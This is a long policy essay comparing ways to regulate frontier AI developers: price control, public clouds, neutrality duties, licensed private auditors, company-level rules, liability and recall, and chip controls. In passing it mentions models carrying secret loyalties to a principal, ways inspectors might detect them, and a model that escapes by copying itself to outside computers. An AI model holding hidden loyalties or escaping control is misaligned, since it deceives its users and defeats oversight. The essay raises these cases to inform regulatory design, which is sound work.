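Take an imaginary developer that spends $20 billion a year on electricity, staff and other running costs. It has $50 billion invested in data centres and models, which lose $10 billion of their value each year, and the regulator permits a return of 9%. Its allowed revenue is

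$20 billion + $10 billion + (0.09 × $50 billion) = $34.5 billion

If customers use ten quadrillion tokens (words or fragments of words) a year, the price is $3.45 per million tokens.

The calculation is easy, but each number in it is hard to establish for AI. The $10 billion in depreciation is based on capital that lasts five years. That may suit a building, but a frontier model can lose most of its commercial value in months. The table shows how changing one assumption affects the price.

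| Assumption | Allowed revenue ($ billion) | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 34.5 | $3.45 |
| Capital lasts two years instead of five | 49.5 | $4.95 |
| Running costs fall by half | 24.5 | $2.45 |
| Customers use twice as many tokens at no extra cost | 34.5 | $1.73 |
| Developer adds $10 billion of unnecessary data centres | 37.4 | $3.74 |

If running costs fell by half just after the regulator set the price, customers would overpay by $10 billion in a year. Unlike a kilowatt-hour, a token also doesn't provide a fixed amount of service. A developer could train its model to use twice as many tokens per answer and collect twice the money at the same official price.

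The last row illustrates a problem economists have known about since Averch and Johnson (1962), *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint*. If a company's permitted profit depends on its capital, it has a reason to own more capital than it needs. Say the developer can raise money at 7% and earn 9% on it. The unnecessary data centres then bring it $200 million a year in extra profit, while its customers pay another $2.9 billion. The paper also showed that such a company may expand into other regulated markets at a loss, because the additional capital raises its total permitted profit, and that it can drive out rivals whose costs are lower.

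Several studies of electricity companies in the 1970s found this kind of overinvestment, according to *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. The economist Paul Joskow objected that regulators paid more attention to prices than to profits and mostly left companies alone while prices weren't rising. If he was right, price control might do little in AI, where falling costs could let a developer cut its prices slowly and keep most of the savings.

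Price control therefore seems a bad choice while several approved developers compete. Requiring them to publish their prices and charge similar customers the same amount would prevent the worst discrimination without a regulator having to set the price of a token. If the whitelist shrank to a single developer, customers would need more protection, and even a clumsy price limit might be better than none.

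### A public alternative

A government could offer its own service and let customers compare, instead of controlling private prices. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a public cloud, which would give researchers and small developers computing power that didn't come from a competitor. Japan's government was building a supercomputer for this purpose. The plan for a National AI Research Resource in the United States was less clear, and Narechania and Sitaraman warn that it could end up strengthening the existing cloud companies by renting machines from them. Universities and nonprofits could also own a research cloud as a cooperative.

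A public cloud would help Heron's makers train their model and pay for its tests. A public model would be riskier under a whitelist, because the approval body would have to judge its own government's product. Officials would find it awkward to reject the model, and if the president controlled both the model and the body, a hidden loyalty to the president would be harder to discover. An outside evaluator could reduce this danger by holding the public model to the same tests as private models, but a public cloud offers much of the benefit without the danger.

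### Equal customers, unequal answers

An electricity company supplies the same current to a newspaper and its critics and has no influence on what either prints, but an AI model writes some of its customers' words. Even if a developer sold two rival parties the same approved model at the same price and speed, the model could still write better speeches for one party's views than for the other's.

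One might therefore add a duty of neutral content. In July 2026 the FTC published a proposed policy statement that would treat some slanted answers as consumer deception. A developer that put an undisclosed ideological aim ahead of accuracy might have to change its model or add a prominent disclaimer. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argued that developers have no neutral version of a model to return to, because making a model useful always involves choosing which answers are better. A regulator that enforced "accuracy" would only replace the developer's choices with its own.

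The FTC's examples support their suspicion. The proposal warned about developers who correct for "historical injustices" or pursue "so-called 'equity'", both concerns of one side in American politics. President Trump had ordered the FTC's chairman to issue the statement, and since *Slaughter* he can dismiss commissioners who disagree with him. Ramzanali and Rajan name the FTC as one agency that could enforce their equal-access law. Congress would have to write that law narrowly, or regulators could use "neutrality" toward customers as an excuse to police what models say.

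The three groups also cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that the government may not correct what it sees as an imbalance in private expression. They regard concentration in AI as a problem that competition enforcement should address, and they think disclosure rules would be more likely to survive a court challenge than an accuracy standard. For example, a regulator could require a developer to publish how its model responds to matched requests about two parties, and let readers judge the difference.

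Utility duties may still reduce the harm from bias by making it easier to switch to an approved model with a different bias, if there is one. Narechania and Sitaraman caution that neither competition nor regulation is certain to fix algorithmic bias.

The same duties give inspectors a limited way to look for secret loyalties. To enforce equal access, a regulator could send identical requests from accounts under different customers' names and compare the quality of the answers. If a model secretly gave its principal's competitors worse advice, this check might reveal it. The check would miss a model that gave everyone the same subtly disloyal advice, such as always recommending the principal's company. Separation would remove some of a developer's motives for planting a commercial loyalty, but it wouldn't affect a foreign government's motives.

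### Did utility regulators serve the public?

Utility regulation could give developers a second agency to capture. Before developing his theory of capture, George Stigler tested whether regulators achieved anything. Stigler and Friedland's *What Can Regulators Regulate?* (1962) compared electricity prices in regulated and unregulated states in the early 1920s, when about a third of American states had no state regulation. Prices were less than 5% lower in the regulated states, and the difference was statistically weak. Most economists had assumed that regulators were protecting customers from monopoly prices, and the study persuaded many of them to test that assumption.

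The economist Sam Peltzman reported in Chicago Booth Review (1993) that a mistake in preparing the data had made the famous figure for regulation's effect much too small. When he corrected the mistake, regulation appeared to have lowered prices by about a quarter and raised output by more than half. The result was still statistically weak, so it doesn't prove that the regulators succeeded, but it is not evidence that they failed.

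Evidence from other industries is more worrying. Peltzman describes a 1972 survey by William Jordan, which found that regulation had little effect on existing monopolies such as electricity, but typically raised prices and reduced output in industries that would otherwise have been competitive, especially transport. Jordan's conclusion about electricity may rest partly on the mistaken figure, but his conclusion about transport doesn't. AI today looks more like transport because several developers are competing, so regulators who controlled both entry and prices could end up protecting developers from competition with one another.

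Outright corruption also still happens. In 2021 the Ohio electricity company FirstEnergy admitted paying millions of dollars to public officials in return for favours, and agreed to pay a $230 million penalty (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio's *FirstEnergy charged federally, agrees to terms of deferred prosecution settlement*). One official received $4.3 million. ABC News' *Ex-FirstEnergy executives reindicted in Ohio in $60 million corruption scheme* (2026) identifies him as Sam Randazzo, a lawyer and lobbyist whom FirstEnergy paid in 2019, shortly before the governor made him the state's top utility regulator. Prosecutors say he then helped draft and promote a law that included a $1 billion bailout for two nuclear plants linked to the company.

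Randazzo died while facing charges. The trial of two former executives ended in March 2026 without a verdict, and a grand jury indicted them again in June. A main dispute at the trial was whether Randazzo already counted as a public official when he received the money. A ban on working for the industry after leaving office would not have covered a payment made before he took office, so an approval body would also need rules about its officials' earlier income.

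### Which duties are hardest to corrupt?

Supporters of equal access can reply that it gives officials much less to offer developers in exchange for favors than price control does. In the pricing example, raising the permitted return from 9% to 10% would give the developer another $500 million a year. An official could defend either figure with a respectable economic argument, and the cost to each user would be too small for most to notice.

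When a developer cuts off a company like Windsurf, the company knows immediately and has a lot of money at stake. If the law lets it sue the developer directly, as Ramzanali and Rajan suggest it could, a captured regulator can't block the complaint by ignoring it.

This reply is persuasive but incomplete. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that a business may be afraid to report a supplier it depends on, and a slightly slower service is harder to prove than a cancelled contract. Courts and regulators would also have to interpret "unreasonable" and "similarly situated". American regulators have struggled with this kind of language before. Since the late 2000s they have repeatedly tried to make internet providers treat websites equally, and *A Farewell to Net Neutrality* describes these attempts as inconsistent and a source of uncertainty.

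The history of the telephone also shows that utility rules may not stop a company from shutting others out of its network. In 1879, Connecticut applied its telegraph company rules, including equal treatment of customers, to telephones. AT&T still fought for decades to keep other companies' equipment off its network, until a national decision went against it in 1968. Ramzanali credits that decision with opening the way for answering machines, fax machines and modems.

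Specific rules would be less open to dispute than a general ban on unfairness. A court can easily tell whether a developer published its prices, charged a fee for switching or gave the required notice before ending service. Congress could start with those duties and write them into the approval statute, so that a new president or new commissioners couldn't quietly remove them.

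## Could the same safety be had without a government whitelist?

A good alternative to a whitelist would stop dangerous releases about as reliably and be harder to capture or easier on newcomers. The table compares a whitelist with four alternatives.

| | Could it stop a dangerous release in time? | Who could capture it? | What would it do to entry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government whitelist | Yes, if the tests work | Incumbents or officials | Every covered newcomer pays and waits |
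| Licensed private auditors | Only if developers need a certificate before release | Developers, as the auditors' customers | Little harm if only large developers need an auditor |
| Regulation of the company | Depends on the regulator's powers | The few companies it covers, or officials | Little harm below the spending threshold |
| Liability and recall | No, except by deterrence | Courts are hard to capture, but legislatures can grant immunity | Newcomers can sell at once, though open-weight developers face more legal risk |
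| Control of computing power | Yes, for models that need large data centres | Governments that control the chips | Depends on whether developers must share their methods |

### Hiring a regulator

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019. In a later version, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), they argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI. Industry standards bodies have more of that skill, but nobody elected them to decide questions such as what counts as discrimination. Hadfield and Clark would therefore have the government set the goal and licensed private regulators work out how to reach it.

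They use biological weapons as an example. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer, open-weight or closed, must have a contract with a licensed testing company. A panel of experts would license only testers that could establish with "high confidence" that a model wouldn't help terrorists make certain toxins. Developers could switch testers to save money or time, but they shouldn't be able to find a more lenient one, because a tester that missed the government's goal would lose its licence.

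*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version, in which developers certified by private auditors would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing a model. A developer would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully, and it would still be liable if its own model escaped and defrauded people. Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a group that promotes such auditors under the name "independent verification organisations". He later worked in the White House, and in June 2026 he described OpenAI as his future employer. Clark is at Anthropic, so two of the idea's main advocates have ties to companies that the auditors would inspect. These ties are a reason to look closely at who controls the auditors, though they don't make the idea wrong.

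The fullest legislative version is the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026. According to the sponsors' section-by-section summary, it would work as follows:

1. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, licenses the auditors.
2. Every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue must hire at least one of them. The developer chooses the auditor and presumably pays it, since the summary mentions no other source of money.
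3. The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own safety plan and whether the plan is good enough, then reports to CAISI.
4. CAISI can revoke the licence of an auditor that loses its independence, uses obsolete methods or breaks the rules.

CAISI would also need more money to supervise the auditors. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says the draft would authorise $100 million a year, compared with a current budget of $15 million.

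In July the sponsors turned this part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act and introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives. It requires a licensed auditor only for companies that have earned over $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI in the past three years. The auditor must report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, which gives the developer less chance to soften it. The developer then has 14 days to describe its corrections, and the auditor has seven more to judge whether they are adequate.

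None of this stops a release. A developer could earn most of a frontier model's revenue between two scheduled reports. If the auditor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then issue an emergency order, but the model may already be on sale.

To match a whitelist's safety, the law would have to require a certificate before release. In *What Should Be Done*, Ball suggests that governments could require the largest developers to obtain certification to operate. That would amount to a whitelist of companies, with private firms deciding who is on it. A developer that one auditor treated unfairly could go to another, which would protect it from a captured or vindictive approval body, but a reckless developer could also switch auditors to get certified.

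### Auditors with three customers

Hadfield and Clark themselves describe the main weakness of their proposal. A private regulator has to sell its services to the companies it regulates, so it may help them cheat. They add that competition between regulators will be hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI.

Frontier AI has few developers, so an auditor's income could depend heavily on each client. An auditor with three equal clients loses a third of its income when one leaves, compared with a third of one per cent for an auditor with 300. The credit rating agencies had far more than three paying customers and still gave generous ratings.

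Hadfield and Clark reply that rival auditors would have a reason to expose one another's lax work, and that supervising five or ten auditors is easier than supervising 1,000 companies. The second point is a good one for products that many companies build, such as hiring software or facial recognition, but it doesn't help much with frontier models, where the government might have as many auditors to supervise as developers.

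The threat of losing their licence is supposed to keep auditors honest. In Ball's plan, if an auditor lost its licence, all its clients would lose their protection from lawsuits. A careful developer would therefore avoid an auditor known for leniency, because a disaster caused by another client could lead to the auditor losing its licence and leave the developer exposed to lawsuits. But this rule might also make a licence very hard to revoke. If there were only two auditors, revoking one licence could remove legal protection from half the industry at once, and officials would be tempted to accept a promise of reform instead.

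The FRONTIER Act handles revocation better. An auditor must lose its licence if models it verified turn out to be unacceptably risky, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction. An unsure auditor would therefore have a reason to report its doubts. But the bill defines an acceptable risk as one that a model's expected benefits outweigh, which would give an auditor friendly to developers a lot of discretion.

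Victims could sue an auditor over a bad audit only for death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. The bill forbids developers from making payment depend on the result of a separate, narrower audit of whether they follow their own safety plans, but it leaves officials to set the conflict-of-interest rules for the licensed auditors.

The government could instead assign auditors at random, as Anthropic's June framework proposes for high-stakes cases, and pay them from a levy on developers. Developers then couldn't reward auditors for leniency or for efficiency, though Hadfield and Clark rely on the reward for efficiency to attract investment in better testing methods. With so few customers, the market for audits probably wouldn't be very competitive anyway, so random assignment seems worth losing that incentive.

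Private auditors burden newcomers much less than a whitelist does. Heron's makers wouldn't need a licensed auditor until their company had become enormous. It is unclear whether Congress will pass such a law. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements for companies.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

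A whitelist has to define what counts as a model, and developers keep changing their models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models.

Their best example is o1-mini, which OpenAI released in September 2024, the same month California's governor vetoed a bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It was a much smaller version of o1, a model released alongside it that got better results by spending more time on each question. o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but it was almost certainly below the bill's threshold.

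Even counting the operations is difficult. If a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, should the repeated work count twice? If one model writes the training data for another, should the computation used to write that data count? Regulators could answer these questions, but different states might answer differently, and developers would have an incentive to stay just below the threshold.

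In *What Should Be Done*, Ball adds that models may eventually learn continuously, with parameters that change every hour or differ for each user. An approval body would then have no fixed model to approve.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI to banking. A pill usually doesn't become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can approve it once, but a bank's safe product can become risky overnight if the bank's management fails. A model's safety likewise depends on how its developer monitors users, stops employees from tampering with it and protects it from theft. A regulator that oversees companies could examine all of this, as well as models that the developer uses only internally.

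The rules could, for example, cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research. If a developer split itself into smaller companies to avoid them, courts and regulators could treat those companies as one, as they already do in banking and labour law.

The spending threshold determines which companies are regulated, but not what the rules require. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe options ranging from published safety information to the constant inspection that nuclear power plants receive. Inspectors inside a company might notice a dangerous ability during training, months before a release. But to stop that release, they would need the power either to block one model, which brings back the problem of defining a model, or to suspend the whole company. Even with good evidence, officials might hesitate to suspend a company that supplies thousands of hospitals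 and banks because of the disruption it would cause.

That power would also make political misuse worse, since an official could threaten all of a developer's products at once. Regulatory capture would also be a risk, because inspectors who spent years with the same five companies might come to see problems the way those companies did.

Company regulation creates few barriers for new companies. Heron's makers could release and update their model without anyone's permission, as long as they spent less than $1 billion a year. But this exemption is also the proposal's largest gap, because an exempt company could eventually build a dangerous model. Small-firm exemptions from a whitelist have the same problem.

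Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they "do not have any very good answer" to this. If there were only a few such companies, a second set of company rules might cover them. Otherwise, governments might consider strict limits on who may possess powerful models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would threaten personal liberty and might not work. They are more confident about strengthening critical infrastructure against attack, which would help no matter who built the model.

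### Release first, pay later

Under a fourth approach, which is close to the American default, developers release models when they like and pay for any damage that results. Tort law, which lets people sue over wrongful injury, already applies to AI developers for at least some harms.

Liability works poorly for very large disasters because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a start-up worth $500 million has a model with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the start-up can lose only $500 million, so its expected loss is $500,000. If safety work costing $5 million would remove the danger, society should want the start-up to do it, but the start-up would save money by taking the risk.

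Compulsory insurance could correct this. If the start-up had to carry $10 billion of cover, the insurer's expected payout would be $10 million, and the premium would have to be at least that high. An insurer that knew the start-up had done the safety work would charge much less, so spending $5 million on that work would make sense. The start-up in the earlier market example, with its $12 million margin, would still have about $7 million left, whereas required approval left it with a loss of $3 million.

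But the insurer has to know that the danger is one in 1,000 and that the safety work removes it, and an approval body lacks much the same knowledge. Ball points out that uncertainty about lawsuits caused a panic in the American insurance market in the 1980s, when day-care centres, towns, and makers of vaccines and aircraft struggled to get cover. If insurers refused to cover any model that hadn't passed their own tests, compulsory insurance would become a private whitelist.

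Ball has other doubts about lawsuits. Juries have awarded very different sums for similar injuries, and only about half the money reaches victims. Lawyers also tend to sue the richest company rather than the most responsible one. Ball's example is Manus, a Chinese start-up's AI agent that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus had injured an American, Anthropic would have been the easiest target, even if the start-up was mostly to blame. Ball also expects courts to be hard on open-weight developers, because the developer of a closed model can always do more to prevent misuse.

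Courts are hard to capture because a developer can't cultivate every judge and jury, but it can lobby for immunity. Ball's plan would give developers partial immunity in return for certification. The draft Great American AI Act kept product-liability claims against developers but gave their auditors immunity.

Incident reports and recalls can limit the damage before any lawsuit begins. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as stolen parameters or loss of control of a model. It would have 24 hours to alert law enforcement to an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The June draft allowed 15 days for an ordinary report and protected whistleblowers, who could get their jobs back and twice their lost pay if the company retaliated.

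Recall works best when a model does a little damage many times. If a closed model writes insecure code or gives bad medical advice, switching it off prevents most of the harm it would have done later. But some harms continue after the model is gone:

- A recall can't revive people whom an attack has killed or contain an epidemic that has already spread.
- Someone who has learned how to make a weapon still knows how.
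- Stolen medical records or state secrets remain in the thief's hands.
- Published or stolen parameters can keep circulating, and a model that has copied itself to outside computers may keep running.
- An election result may stand even if a model's hidden bias helped decide it.

Even a fast recall can come too late. Fable had been public for three days when the government ordered Anthropic to restrict it. That would be quick for most products, but a terrorist might need only one afternoon with a sufficiently dangerous model. Liability and recall are therefore a reasonable substitute for approval when the likely harms are small or repairable, but a poor one when a single use could kill thousands of people.

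### Controlling the chips and sharing the methods

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published "Plan A", a proposed agreement between the United States and China to control AI chips. The plan is stricter than a whitelist in some ways, but it is meant to leave room for more companies. Scott Alexander explains and defends it in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

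Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs. Eventually, software in the chips would let either government halt the work. All developers would face the same gradually rising limit on computing power.

Under Plan A, large companies could no longer train new open-weight models after 2030. The plan would require every developer to publish the research behind its models, so that another company with as much computing power could build something comparable. This is meant to stop closed models from giving a few developers too much power. Other countries would receive a share of the computing power for joining.

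If governments adopted the plan, the AI Futures Project expects that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. Alexander elsewhere gives the goal as 10 to 15 companies in three to five countries, so these numbers are rough. If exactly ten companies, including the leader, held all the computing power, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be between 1,000, if all ten had equal shares, and about 1,560, if two tied for the lead and the other eight each had a quarter as much as either leader. Both figures are below the American threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market and the index of about 2,075 for AI revenue in early 2026, though shares of computing power and revenue aren't directly comparable.

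Chip control could stop a dangerous model before anyone had trained it, which a release whitelist can't do. Evading it with ordinary devices would be hard, because Alexander reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. But the plan wouldn't remove open-weight models that people already have. Publishing research could also weaken the chip controls, because a more efficient training method helps someone with a small, hidden data centre as much as it helps a registered company.

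Alexander compares the chip rules to those for addictive medicines such as Xanax. The factories and pharmacies that handle these medicines also register and accept inspections, and this hasn't turned the country into a police state. That is a fair answer to people who fear they would need a licence for a laptop. It doesn't address political misuse, because a government that can switch off a data centre has more power over a developer than one that can only refuse to list a single model. Ball's 2025 paper also argues that chips able to check what their owners are computing would create a weakness that hackers could exploit, or give the government a way to spy on users.

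Alexander's own main doubt is that a government might ban new open-weight models, which concentrates power, without adopting the part of the plan that spreads it, the duty to publish research. Foreign competition might not help Americans much then, because the US government could order foreign companies to block American users, and he expects they would comply.

Lobbying makes this outcome more likely. Developers of closed models would have good reason to support a ban on open-weight models, which are free competitors to their own, and to oppose a requirement to publish their most valuable research. A law could guard against this by delaying the ban until developers had begun publishing, and by ending it automatically if they stopped.
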